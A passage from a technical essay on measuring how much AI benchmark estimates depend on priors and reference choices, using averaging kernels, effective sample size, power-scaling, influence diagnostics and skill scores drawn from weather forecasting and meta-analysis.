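Given T's coding result, the mathematics estimate would be 62.8 whether T's true mathematics score were 40 or 90. All the data on T concern coding. They change the mathematics estimate and reduce its uncertainty from 10 points to 7.0, but the relationship used to infer mathematics scores from coding scores comes entirely from earlier models.

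The mathematics row of the prior's part, I − A, is (−0.64, 1). Raising the prior mean for mathematics by 10 points therefore raises the mathematics estimate by 10 points, but raising the prior mean for coding by 10 points lowers it by 6.4, because T's coding score of 70 is then less exceptional. So if an evaluator removes some models that are weak at coding from the reference population without changing the mathematics average, T's predicted mathematics score will fall.

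Averaging the benchmarks hides this. The average of the two estimates is 64.4, and its row in the kernel is (0.72, 0), the average of the two rows above. Ideally it would be (0.5, 0.5). If a leaderboard filled in the missing score and published the average, T's actual mathematics ability would have no effect on that average, even though the two subjects would appear to have equal weight.

The next table compares this case with two others. In one, the correlation is zero. In the other, the evaluator also runs the mathematics benchmark, with the same amount of noise, and T scores 50.

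| | Coding only, correlation 0.8 | Coding only, correlation 0 | Both benchmarks, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding estimate | 66 | 66 | 63.2 |
| Mathematics estimate | 62.8 | 50 | 54.3 |
| Kernel row for coding | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.66, 0.22 |
| Kernel row for mathematics | 0.64, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.22, 0.66 |
| Degrees of freedom | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Information content | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits | 1.94 bits |

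The two coding-only cases have the same degrees of freedom and information content, even though their mathematics estimates are almost 13 points apart. These summary numbers don't measure how much the estimate for one benchmark depends on data from another, so a reader also needs the rows of the kernel.

Running the mathematics benchmark adds only 0.52 degrees of freedom, less than the 0.80 from the coding benchmark, because the coding result had already made some mathematics scores more likely than others. The diagonal entry for coding also falls, from 0.80 to 0.66, because the coding estimate now uses T's mathematics result too. The prior has not become more important, since the coding row now sums to 0.88, up from 0.80. A diagonal entry below 1 can therefore mean that an estimate depends partly on the test model's other results, on the prior, or on both.

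### Subtracting the prior

A reader who has the estimate, the prior means and the kernel can remove the prior means. Hoffman gives the formula:

estimate − (I − A) × prior = A × truth + noise.

In the Beta example, this is 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.40. Dividing by 0.5 recovers the observed score of 0.80.

In the two-benchmark example, (I − A) × prior is 10 for coding and 18 for mathematics. Subtracting these from the estimates leaves 56 and 44.8. Dividing 56 by 0.8 and 44.8 by 0.64 gives 70 both times, which is T's coding score. Both estimates therefore contain the same single measurement, which was hard to see until the prior's part was removed, and no calculation can produce a second measurement from them.

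Hoffman proposes the subtraction for weather forecasting, where a computer model of the atmosphere has to take in satellite data. The forecaster subtracts the prior from the retrieval and compares the result with the computer model's own profile multiplied by A, rather than treating the retrieval as a direct measurement of the air. Both sides of the comparison then have the same amount of blurring. Because the prior cancels out, the retrieval can start from the best prior available, even the forecast itself.

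The same approach would help an AI evaluator check an old estimate against a better one. Suppose someone later tests T thoroughly and finds that its true scores are 72 in coding and 45 in mathematics. The earlier mathematics estimate of 62.8 looks badly wrong. But the expected results of the original method are

50 + 0.8 × (72 − 50) = 67.6 for coding, and 50 + 0.64 × (72 − 50) = 64.1 for mathematics.

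The published estimates of 66 and 62.8 are both within two points of these values, so the coding test worked as designed. The mathematics estimate was wrong because T is much worse at mathematics than its coding would suggest, and rerunning the coding test wouldn't have revealed that.

Publishing the kernel also lets readers replace the prior means with their own, by adding (I − A) × (new prior − old prior) to the estimates. Someone who knows that T's developer trained it almost entirely on code might lower the prior mean for mathematics from 50 to 30, and the mathematics estimate would fall from 62.8 to 42.8. Changing the covariances takes more work, because A depends on them.

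Some satellite teams already publish what readers need to separate the prior's part of an estimate from the data's part. For example, carbon dioxide data from NASA's OCO-2 satellite come with averaging kernels. *WOMBAT* (Zammit-Mangion, Bertolacci and colleagues, 2021) describes these kernels and presents a method for working out where the gas enters and leaves the air. An AI leaderboard could let readers make the same separation by publishing A, the prior means and both covariance matrices alongside its estimates.

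### Comparing estimates that used different priors

Suppose two evaluators both see T answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One starts from Beta(60, 40) and reports 0.70, and the other starts from Beta(40, 60) and reports 0.60. To compare such estimates, Rodgers and Connor first shift them to a common prior mean, x_c:

shifted estimate = estimate − (I − A)(xₐ − x_c).

With a common prior mean of 0.50, the two estimates become

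0.70 − 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.65, and 0.60 − 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.65.

The whole disagreement came from the priors.

Shifting isn't enough when the kernels differ. Suppose both evaluators use Beta(60, 40), but one asks 100 questions and the other asks 300. If T's true accuracy is 0.80 and there is no noise, they report 0.70 and 0.75. Neither has made a mistake. The larger test has a kernel of 0.75 instead of 0.5, so the prior pulls its estimate down less. In general, after the shift,

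difference between estimates = (A₁ − A₂)(truth − x_c) + noise from both.

Rodgers and Connor reduce this difference by using the more detailed measurement to simulate the less detailed one. In the example, passing the larger test's estimate through the smaller test's kernel gives

0.60 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.675.

This is 0.025 from the smaller test's 0.70, half the original gap. Passing the smaller test's estimate through the larger test's kernel works less well. It also gives 0.675, but that is 0.075 from the larger test's 0.75. When estimating a single number, an evaluator could instead recover the raw score of 0.80 from both tests, but that is impossible when the data leave some quantities undetermined.

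Rodgers and Connor calculated that directly comparing the MOPITT and ground spectrometer profiles would give differences with a standard deviation of about half the natural variability. Using the ground instrument to simulate MOPITT would reduce this to about 20%, but using MOPITT to simulate the ground instrument would hardly reduce it. If the two retrievals aren't equally suited to the atmospheres being compared, the comparison also has to reweight them for a common prior covariance.

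They also warn against the usual check of whether two sets of error bars overlap, because it assumes the errors are independent. The errors of two retrievals both depend partly on how far the true atmosphere is from the prior, so the retrievals tend to be wrong together. Benchmark predictions that rely on the same earlier models also tend to be wrong together.

A common prior can also be wrong. Nguyen and Hobbs (2020) argue in *Intercomparison of Remote Sensing Retrievals* that the full correction does not remove all bias caused by priors, contrary to a widespread belief. They simulated two carbon dioxide instruments whose prior means were 1% and 2% too low. The retrievals were off by 1.5 and 3.0 parts per million on average. After the full correction, the two retrievals still differed by 0.68 parts per million when the common prior mean was 1% too low, and by 1.37 when it was 2% too low.

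By Rodgers and Connor's formula, the shift alone would have removed the average difference between the simulated instruments in that experiment, because their kernels were identical. The leftover difference came from the later steps, which blurred one retrieval a second time. With the shift alone, though, both retrievals would still have been 1.5 or 3.0 parts per million from the truth. The Beta example has the same problem, since both evaluators end up at 0.65 for a model that got 80% of its questions right.

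A weaker common prior reduces the bias. When Nguyen and Hobbs kept the prior mean 1% too low but used a much wider prior covariance, the leftover difference fell from 0.68 to 0.15 parts per million. Making that covariance 1,000 times larger reduced the difference to about 0.01. However, the comparison can become noisier, because a weak prior does little to reduce the effect of measurement noise.

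### When the kernel changes with the answer

The derivation assumed that measurements respond linearly to the truth. When they don't, A describes the response only near one point and can differ greatly from one model to another.

Suppose an evaluator gives models 20 questions of difficulty 0 and estimates ability with the Rasch model, using a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a model of average ability, A is 0.83. A model with a true ability of 4 gets 19.6 questions right on average, for an estimate of about 2.01. A model with a true ability of 5 gets 19.9 right, for an estimate of about 2.08. The extra unit of true ability raises the estimate by only 0.07 because the test is too easy to separate these models.

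The prior pulls the estimate, 2.01, far below the true ability. But the evaluator doesn't know the true ability and would have to calculate the kernel at the estimate. That gives 0.68, which wrongly suggests that the estimate depends mostly on the data.

Rodgers and Connor accept a linear calculation if it is accurate across the range covered by the error bars, and suggest simulation for severely nonlinear problems. In the Rasch example, the true ability of 4 is about 3.5 standard errors above the estimate, well outside the error bars.

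In *A Systematic Retrieval Analysis of Secondary Eclipse Spectra I*, Line, Wolf and colleagues (2013) tested how much the linear approximation matters. They created artificial spectra of a hot, Jupiter-like planet and estimated its temperature and composition in three ways, including Rodgers's method and a method that drew many samples from the full distribution of possible answers. The methods agreed on detailed spectra with little noise but disagreed on coarse, noisy ones. Noisy data give the prior more weight, so the methods disagreed where an evaluator most needs to measure that weight.

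They also found that a supposedly uninformative prior can affect the result. With only a few measurements, the estimated ratio of carbon to oxygen was biased towards two values, one near the Sun's ratio and one near 1. A prior that is flat for one quantity usually isn't flat for another quantity calculated from it. For example, a flat prior on Rasch ability from −5 to 5 implies a 28% chance that a model gets over 90% of difficulty-0 questions right, whereas a flat prior on accuracy implies a 10% chance.

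### What the kernel takes for granted

Even in a linear problem, A shows only how much weight the evaluator's formula gives to the prior and to the data. Whether those weights are sensible depends on the covariances and K.

Suppose the noise in the coding benchmark has a standard deviation of 10, but the evaluator assumes it is 5. The evaluator still calculates a kernel of 0.8 and reports an uncertainty of 4.5 points. The estimate gives T's true score a weight of 0.8, but it gives the larger noise the same weight, so the actual uncertainty is 8.2 points. The correct weight is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 60 instead of 66.

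An error in K is harder to notice. K is based on the assumption that T's benchmark score rises by one point for each point of true ability. If T's developer had trained it on the coding questions, and this had raised its score by 15 points without making it better at coding, the coding estimate would be 12 points too high and the mathematics estimate 9.6 points too high. The kernel would be the same as for an uninflated score, so a large share for the data does not protect the estimate against bad data.

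The dust study has a similar limitation, because its 8.07 degrees of freedom depend on an optical calculation that treats the grains as spheres, which real dust isn't. Alalam and colleagues therefore describe their adjusted grain sizes as consistent with the light measurements, and don't claim that these sizes are more accurate than the particle counters' measurements.

The prior must also come from somewhere other than the data. In a later step of the same study, the starting values came partly from the light measurements, so Alalam and colleagues do not call those values a prior in the strict sense. An AI evaluator would break this rule by including T in the average used as T's prior. T's score would then affect the estimate twice, but the kernel would count it only once.

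Errors in the prior for other unknowns can also affect a model's estimated ability. If a leaderboard estimates a judge's preference for long answers together with the models' abilities, the kernel will have a column for that preference. Suppose the entry for T in that column is 0.3. If the judge's preference is 2 points stronger than its prior value, T's estimated ability will be 0.6 points too high. Rodgers and Connor call this interference error and count it separately from noise.

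Evaluators can partly check the prior by comparing T's score with the range the prior predicts. In the Beta example, the prior and the sampling noise imply an observed score of 60%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. T's 80% is 2.9 standard deviations above that, which suggests that T differs from the earlier models and that the prior shouldn't have half the weight. In the two-benchmark example, T's coding score of 70 is 1.8 standard deviations above the prediction, which is unusual but not alarming.

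That check can't test the correlation between coding and mathematics, because T has only one score. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 among earlier models but only 0.3 among models like T. The right mathematics estimate would then be 54.8 instead of 62.8. The evaluator's formula would have a typical error of 10.6 points instead of the reported 7.0. Ignoring T's coding score and predicting 50 would be more accurate, with a typical error of 10. The formula's kernel would still be 0.64 for coding and 0 for mathematics. The zero doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, and only running the mathematics benchmark would change it.

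## How can the prior's share be measured when no formula gives it?

Programs that rate models or predict their scores often return an estimate without an averaging kernel. An evaluator can still work out how many observations the prior counts for, or vary one input at a time and see how much the estimate changes. Statisticians, weather forecasters and medical researchers have developed several ways to do this.

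### How many observations is the prior worth?

A Beta(60, 40) prior is equivalent to 100 questions, but the strength of most priors is harder to determine. *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior* (Morita, Thall and Müller, 2008) proposes a general definition of a prior's effective sample size as the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. The calculation has four steps.

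1. Replace the prior with a very vague one that has the same mean.
2. Work out how m hypothetical observations would update the vague prior.
3. Measure how sharply the logarithm of the updated distribution curves at the prior mean. Narrower distributions curve more sharply.
4. Find the m that makes this curvature equal to the original prior's.

For Beta(3, 7), this gives 10, as it should. For a normal prior on a directly measured quantity, the effective sample size is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. In the earlier coding example, that is 25/100, so the prior is worth a quarter of a benchmark run. One real run then has a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8, which matches the averaging kernel.

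How much the same prior counts depends on the test. In the Rasch model, a prior on ability with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds 1 to the curvature of the log posterior, and each question adds p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. At average ability, a question of difficulty 0 adds 0.25, so the prior counts as much as 4 such questions. A question of difficulty 3 adds only 0.045, so the prior counts as much as about 22 of those.

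When there are several unknowns, a single figure for the prior's share can hide large differences between them. Morita and colleagues examined the prior for a trial of two cancer drugs given together. It held as much information as data from 547 patients for the first drug's own effect, 757 for the second drug's and 0.01 for their interaction, but only 1.5 overall. All four figures were reasonable because doctors knew each drug well and had no data on the combination. An evaluator who estimates several abilities should likewise report a figure for each.

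Outside simple cases, the answer depends on whether statisticians compare the two distributions by variance, curvature or some other measure. *Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* leaves that choice to the user. In *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) give the example of a Student-t prior, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Comparing variances makes the prior equivalent to 33 observations, because the tails inflate its variance. Comparing curvature at the mean gives 133, because the peak is sharp, and averaging the curvature over the whole prior gives 67.

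Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer the last definition because it passes a consistency test, which says that N new observations should raise the effective sample size by N on average. But more than one definition can pass. In *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026), which covers models of how several variables depend on each other, three definitions pass exactly, and so would any definition that subtracts a fixed number from the prior's degrees of freedom.

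These disagreements matter when an evaluator deliberately allows for unusual models, for example by mixing a narrow prior for ordinary models with a wide one for new kinds. According to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019), the Morita method tends to give high figures for mixtures, while matching the mean and variance gives low ones. With hierarchical models, which estimate both the unknowns and the population each one comes from, the evaluator must also decide which level's prior to count. Morita, Thall and Müller (2012) give a definition for each level in *Prior Effective Sample Size in Conditionally Independent Hierarchical Models*.

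The effective sample size also doesn't depend on the test model's actual results. Questions of difficulty 0 are too easy for a model with an ability of 4, so the Rasch prior is worth about 57 such questions for that model, not 4.

Even so, the calculation is a quick way to check a published analysis. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian regressions to estimate the quality of AI models and the biases of their judges together. One of its simulated examples has 200 scores on a ten-point scale. A rough calculation like the Rasch one suggests that the prior on the difference between the two AI models carries only about as much information as three scores, so it should hardly affect the comparison. The prior on the boundary between the lowest two scores is much narrower, and its effect is harder to work out by hand.

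### Making the prior stronger or weaker

Power-scaling measures such effects directly. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, raise the prior to a power α:

new distribution ∝ prior^α × likelihood.

Raising the prior to a power α weakens it if α is below 1 and strengthens it if α is above 1. Raising the likelihood to such a power instead is like having less or more data.

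The evaluator often doesn't need to refit anything. Bayesian programs usually return thousands of plausible values for each unknown. To estimate the effect of raising the prior to the power α, the evaluator weights each set of values by prior^(α − 1) and recalculates the average. With α at 0.5, a set of values that is a quarter as probable as another under the prior gets twice the weight. This works well only for small changes, so Kallioinen and colleagues keep α close to 1 and use a procedure that detects when the weights are unreliable.

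The Beta example is simple enough to calculate exactly even for large changes. Halving the exponent on Beta(60, 40) turns it into Beta(30.5, 20.5), and T's 80 correct answers out of 100 then give (30.5 + 80) / (51 + 100), or 0.73.

| Change | Estimate of T's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Prior's exponent halved | 0.73 |
| Prior's exponent doubled | 0.67 |
| Likelihood's exponent halved | 0.67 |
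| Likelihood's exponent doubled | 0.73 |

Based on the derivative at α = 1, the estimate falls by 0.033 per doubling of the prior's exponent and rises by 0.035 per doubling of the likelihood's.

Opposite movements like these suggest that the prior and the data conflict. If only the likelihood's exponent matters, the data dominate. If the prior's exponent matters much more than the likelihood's, the data are weak. Kallioinen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects an event about once in 1,000 cases and sees none in 100. An AI evaluator who looks for a rare failure and finds none in 100 attempts has the same problem.

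Kallioinen and colleagues found a conflict between the prior and the data in a regression that predicts body fat from 13 measurements. They had given every coefficient the same prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but it mattered only for the wrist circumference coefficient. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a one-unit difference in wrist size can go with a much larger difference in body fat, and the prior was too narrow to allow for this. After they rescaled the priors to suit each measurement, the wrist coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity to the prior disappeared. They warn against adjusting priors repeatedly just to make the warnings stop.

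Power-scaling is better at detecting conflict between the prior and the data than at measuring the prior's weight. If T's score matches the prior mean, as with 60 correct answers out of 100, changing the exponent barely moves the estimate. Kallioinen and colleagues' main measure compares whole distributions, so it would detect the change in the estimate's uncertainty. But doubling the prior's exponent reduces the standard deviation by only 18%, which probably wouldn't reach their suggested threshold for a warning.

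The method also can't move a prior's centre independently of its strength, and it has no effect on a flat prior. Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top-level prior in a hierarchical model. For an AI leaderboard, that would be the prior on the whole population of models. Scaling only that prior would leave the population's pull on T at its original strength, so the test could miss most of the information borrowed from earlier models.

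METR removed its slope penalty by increasing C from 10 to 100,000. This was equivalent to raising the prior to the power 0.0001, an extreme case of power-scaling.

### How much does each observation count?

Weather forecasters estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining new observations with an earlier forecast, which serves as the prior. In early 2003, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts did this with about 1.5 million observations and 2.8 million unknowns. Cardinali, Pezzulli and Andersson, in *Influence matrix diagnostic of a data assimilation system*, measured how much the observations contributed to the estimate.

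They define an observation's influence as the change in its own fitted value when the observed value rises by one unit. These influences form the diagonal of the influence matrix, and their sum, the trace, equals the degrees of freedom for signal from the averaging kernel. The full matrix was too large to calculate, so they approximated the diagonal.

The average influence on 13 February 2003 was 0.15, so Cardinali and colleagues attribute 15% of the analysis to the new observations and 85% to the earlier forecast. But the forecast already contained information from earlier observations. If every twelve-hour update gave new data a weight of 15%, a forecast would keep only about 1% of the weight after two weeks (28 updates). An estimate can therefore be very well informed even when the latest data have a low share.

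Ozone measurements, for example, had little influence on any one update, but the fuller version of *Influence matrix diagnostic of a data assimilation system* explains that they still matter because ozone lasts long enough for the forecasting model to carry the information forward for days.

This defence doesn't automatically apply to AI scores. The weather forecast is based on earlier measurements of the same atmosphere, whereas a reference population contains measurements of other models. A prior with 85% of the weight is easier to defend if it comes from earlier tests of T itself.

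The average influence also understates what observations contribute together. Cardinali and colleagues consider two observations very close together, each as accurate as the forecast. The best estimate weights the two observations and the forecast equally, so the average influence of an observation is one third, even though the observations together supply two thirds of the estimate. In the Beta example, each of T's 100 answers has an influence of 0.5%, although together they have half the weight. An evaluator estimating one number from many answers should report the sum of their influences.

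The influence also gives the effect of deleting an observation without refitting:

change in its fitted value = influence / (1 − influence) × (observed value − fitted value).

In the earlier example with both benchmarks, T scored 70 in coding, the fitted value was 63.2 and the influence was 0.66. Deleting the coding score would lower the coding estimate by 0.66/0.34 × 6.8, or about 13.2 points, to 50. Refitting from the mathematics score alone gives the same answer.

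This shortcut is exact only for linear problems, and approximate influences can be badly wrong. In a version of the calculation that needs less computation, 67% of the influences for one satellite channel came out above 1, which is impossible under the method's assumptions about noise. Across all observations, about 2% of influences were above 1.

### Which comparisons support a rating?

Medical researchers often need to compare treatments that no trial has compared directly. Network meta-analysis does this by combining trials of other pairs, much as a Bradley-Terry fit predicts the result between two models that were never matched against each other. *Estimating the contribution of studies in network meta-analysis* (Papakonstantinou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much each direct comparison contributes to the combined estimate.

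Papakonstantinou and colleagues' main example has four options for chronic ear discharge: no treatment, antiseptics, quinolone antibiotics and other antibiotics. No trial had compared the other antibiotics with no treatment. The network estimate for that pair is a weighted sum of the five direct comparisons, and each weight can be positive or negative depending on the direction of the comparison. They turn the weights into percentages as follows.

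1. Treat the weights as flows of evidence from one treatment to the other.
2. Find the shortest path between the two treatments. Its flow is the smallest flow on any of its steps.
3. Subtract that flow from each step and repeat until nothing remains.
4. Divide each path's flow equally among its steps, then add up the shares for each comparison.

| Path from no treatment to other antibiotics | Flow | Share for each step |
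|---|---|---|
| Through quinolones | 0.603 | 30.1% |
| Through antiseptics | 0.368 | 18.4% |
| Through antiseptics, then quinolones | 0.029 | 1.0% |

The comparison of antiseptics with no treatment lies on two paths, so it contributes 18.4% + 1.0% = 19.4%. For other pairs of treatments, these shares show how much of an estimate comes from weak trials. For example, trials with a high risk of bias supplied more than half of the evidence comparing antiseptics with other antibiotics.

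The same calculation works for a leaderboard if each pair's log-odds replace the treatment effect. Suppose T and B have never played each other, but each has played 400 matches against A and 100 against C, all with fairly even results. The path through A has four times as much data, so it gets 80% of the weight and the path through C gets 20%. The matches between T and A and those between A and B each contribute 40%.

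These percentages don't measure how much a bias would change the estimate. If T's developer trained it specifically to beat A, raising its log-odds against A by 0.3, T's estimated advantage over B would rise by 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The increase depends on the weight of 0.8 rather than the 40% share, because step 4 splits each path's flow equally by convention. Papakonstantinou and colleagues likewise warn that a biased trial with a small share can have a large effect. Biases can also cancel. If the judge overrates A by the same amount against everyone, T looks worse against A but A looks better against B, so the comparison between T and B doesn't change.

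In some networks, the choice of paths also affects the shares. A leaderboard should therefore publish the original weights as well as the percentages.

### A procedure for AI scores

An evaluator can combine these ideas into a test that works with almost any fitting program.

1. Save T's answers, the reference models' results and the program's settings. Refit several times without changing anything, to see how much the estimate varies by chance.
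2. Remove one reference model and all its results, refit and record T's new estimate. Put the model back and repeat for each of the others. Then remove groups of similar models together, such as all those from one developer, because near-duplicates can hide each other's influence.
3. Raise each numerical input slightly, then lower it by the same amount, refitting each time. The derivative is the difference between the two estimates divided by the difference between the two inputs. For right-or-wrong answers, change the weight of an answer instead.
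4. Power-scale the prior and T's data separately.
5. Publish the derivatives and the largest changes from step 2.

If a removed model sets the zero of the scale, the evaluator needs to fix the scale another way first, or compare only the differences between models' scores.

Suppose five earlier models scored 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on a benchmark, and T scores 80 on a short version, where the noise has a standard deviation of 6. The fitting program uses the earlier models' mean, 60, and variance, 62.5, as the prior. T's score gets a weight of 62.5 / (62.5 + 6²), about 0.63, so the estimate is 60 + 0.63 × 20, about 72.7.

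| Reference model's score | T's estimate without that model | Change in T's estimate per point added to that score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.9 | −0.30 |
| 55 | 73.8 | −0.11 |
| 60 | 74.0 | +0.07 |
| 65 | 73.0 | +0.26 |
| 70 | 69.6 | +0.44 |

Removing the weakest model lowers T's estimate, even though it raises the prior mean to 62.5. It also reduces the prior variance to 41.7, which lowers the weight of T's score to 0.54. The lower weight reduces the estimate by more than the higher mean raises it. An averaging kernel calculated with a fixed prior variance would leave out the change in variance and give each reference model a derivative of 0.07.

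A short note beside the score could give the main results. T's estimate of 72.7 rises by 0.63 for each point added to T's own score and by 0.44 for each point added to the score of the strongest reference model. Removing any one reference model gives an estimate between 69.6 and 74.0. That range isn't a confidence interval, because all five reference models could differ from T in the same way.

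## How should the choice and the noise of a reference be handled?

Removing a reference model and refitting shows how much a score depends on that model, but not which reference an evaluator should choose. The reference's own score also contains error.

### Scores as a share of the possible gain

Weather forecasters compare a forecast with a naive one, such as the average weather for the date. They often report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

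skill score = (score − reference) / (perfect score − reference).

A skill score gives the naive reference forecast 0% and a perfect forecast 100%. For errors, where a perfect score is zero, the formula is 1 − (forecast's error / reference's error). *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* explains that skill scores are meant to put a gain in accuracy into context.

Several scores in AI and economics have the same form.

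| Score | What gets 0% | What gets 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast skill score | A naive forecast | A perfect forecast |
| Human-normalised game score | Random play | A human player |
| Performance gap recovered | A weak model | A strong model trained on correct answers |
| Completeness | A naive prediction | The best prediction that the available information allows |

Performance gap recovered is a metric from weak-to-strong training, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. Suppose the weak model scores 40, and the strong model scores 50 when trained on the weak model's answers and 60 when trained on correct answers. The strong model has recovered (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 50%, of the gap. If the weak model had scored 45 and the other scores had stayed the same, the result would be 5/15, or 33%.

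With a skill score S, each extra point for the reference lowers the result by about

(1 − S) / (perfect score − reference).

In the example, a one-point error in the reference's score changes the normalised score by about 2.5 percentage points when the reference scores 40 and 4.4 when it scores 45. Normalised scores are therefore least reliable when the reference is close to the ceiling. With a reference of 55, the same score of 50 would become −100%.

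On a single test, changing the reference can't change the ranking of the test models, provided that the reference stays below the ceiling. But it can change their ranking by average score over several tests. Suppose program A scores 50 in one game and 500 in another, program B scores 10 and 1,000, and random play scores 0 in both. If the reference is a human who scores 10 and 1,000, A averages 275% and B averages 100%. If the reference is a better player who scores 100 and 1,000, A averages 50% and B averages 55%, so B is now ahead even though neither program's raw scores have changed.

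### Which naive forecast?

Forecasters usually choose one of two naive methods as the reference. Climatology predicts the long-run average, and persistence predicts that the latest weather will continue. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the more accurate method should be the reference. A combination of the two is more accurate than either alone, so using it as the reference gives lower skill scores. Researchers had known this for about 30 years, but Murphy found that it had little effect on how forecasters chose a reference.

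The size of the effect depends on how similar consecutive days are. Let s² be the variance of the weather around its average and r the correlation between one day and the next. The mean squared errors are

- s² for climatology,
- 2(1 − r)s² for persistence,
- (1 − r²)s² for the best combination, which starts at the long-run average and moves a fraction r of the way towards today's value.

Persistence is better than climatology when r is above 0.5. If s² is 100 and r is 0.6, a forecast with a mean squared error of 50 gets these skill scores.

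| Reference | Reference's error | Forecast's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 100 | 50% |
| Persistence | 80 | 38% |
| Best combination | 64 | 22% |

Evaluators who predict benchmark scores have a similar choice of reference. They can use the average score of earlier models, which is like climatology, or the score of the same developer's latest model, which is like persistence. Pairwise judging of easy problems had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for predicting the average, which gives a skill of 81%. If predicting that each model would match its developer's previous one had an error of 0.50, the skill would be only 48%. The judge's predictions would still be useful, but they would improve less on a simple guess.

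Murphy's reasoning applies to naive predictions, so it doesn't mean that a win-rate benchmark should use the strongest available opponent, which may be the least informative.

The reference should also come from data separate from those used for scoring. Hamill and Juras (2006) warn in *Measuring forecast skill* that climatology calculated from a small sample fits that sample too well, which makes the forecast's skill look too low. With ten independent observations, their own average has about 10% less squared error than the true long-run average. A forecast with half the squared error of true climatology would then appear to have a skill of about 44% instead of 50%.

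### Skill that comes from pooling

Even a sensible reference can give misleading results when an evaluator combines groups with different averages. Hamill and Juras simulated two islands, one warmer than the other, with unpredictable daily weather. The forecasts were random draws from each island's usual weather, so they should have had no skill. But three standard skill measures gave them positive scores when the researchers pooled the islands, and the scores were higher when the islands' climates differed more.

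For example, suppose 90% of days are warm on one island and 10% on another, and forecasters on each island always give that percentage as the chance of a warm day. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.09 on both islands. Half of all days across the two islands are warm, and always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Measured against that forecast, the islands' forecasters appear to have a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25, or 64%, all of which comes from knowing which island each forecast is for.

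The same thing can happen when an evaluator predicts which questions T will answer correctly. If earlier models get 90% of the easy questions right and 10% of the hard ones, a method that only separates easy questions from hard ones can have a skill of 64%, even if it uses no information about how T differs from earlier models.

Tests for training data have this problem too. Suppose 90% of the training texts and 10% of the unseen texts are medical. A detector that only recognises medical language would have an AUC of 0.90 overall, but 0.5 within the medical texts and within the others.

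Pooling can also give the groups unequal weight. In a second simulation, Hamill and Juras measured forecasts of an unusually warm day with the equitable threat score:

(hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits).

Forecasts for one island had no skill (−0.002), and forecasts for the other scored 0.533. The two scores average about 0.27, but the pooled score was 0.499. Unusually warm days were about 11 times as common on the second island, which supplied over 98% of the hits.

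The effect was also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the mainland United States. The score was 0.415 when they pooled all the locations. It fell to about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often it rained that much, scored each group separately and averaged the scores, weighted by group size.

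Hamill and Juras recommend this kind of separate scoring when the samples are large enough. With separate scoring, a small group's score can be very noisy, and one extreme group can distort the average. Another remedy is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a day warmer than the local median. An AI evaluator could similarly ask whether T does better than the median earlier model on each benchmark. Hamill and Juras also advise checking that a climatological forecast gets a score of zero before scoring anything else.

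### A realistic ceiling

The top of the scale needs as much care as the bottom. People differ, so a perfect prediction of every person's choice may be impossible with the information available. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore replace perfection with the best achievable prediction:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

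The researchers applied this to data from 179 students, who gave the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The naive prediction was the lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory allows people to value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Cumulative prospect theory also allows them to treat gains and losses differently and to misjudge probabilities. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted each answer using the average of other answers for the same lottery.

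| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness | Skill if the ceiling were zero error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% | 4% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% | 35% |
| Average answer for that lottery | 65.58 | 100% | 37% |

Cumulative prospect theory does poorly compared with perfect prediction, but it captures nearly everything that can be predicted from the prizes and probabilities in these data. A better theory would need more information, such as each person's answers to other questions. Fudenberg and colleagues caution that all the lotteries had only two outcomes and that the theory may do well because it is flexible enough to fit many patterns.

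Completeness still depends on the naive prediction. Fudenberg and colleagues note that using the overall average answer as the naive prediction would make prospect theory look even more complete. If that prediction had an error of 300, for example, prospect theory's completeness would rise from 95% to 99%, but expected utility's would rise from 11% to 85%. A weak reference makes both theories look good and hides most of the difference between them.

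AI judges' scores should be compared with a similar ceiling. Suppose the majority's choice between two answers matches an individual voter's choice 80% of the time. No judge that sees only the answers can predict individual votes better than that. Guessing would predict 50% of votes, so a judge that predicts 71% has achieved 42% of the possible improvement if the ceiling is taken to be 100%, but 70% if it is taken to be 80%.

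### When the reference's error cancels

Suppose an evaluator estimates the scores of test model T and reference R, each with some error. The variance of the difference is

Var(T − R) = Var(T) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(T, R).

If the errors are independent, the covariance is zero and the variances add. When two test models share a reference, however,

(T₁ − R) − (T₂ − R) = T₁ − T₂,

so the reference's error disappears. Suppose R's score has a standard error of 4 points, and T₁'s and T₂'s have standard errors of 2.

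| Comparison | Standard error |
|---|---|
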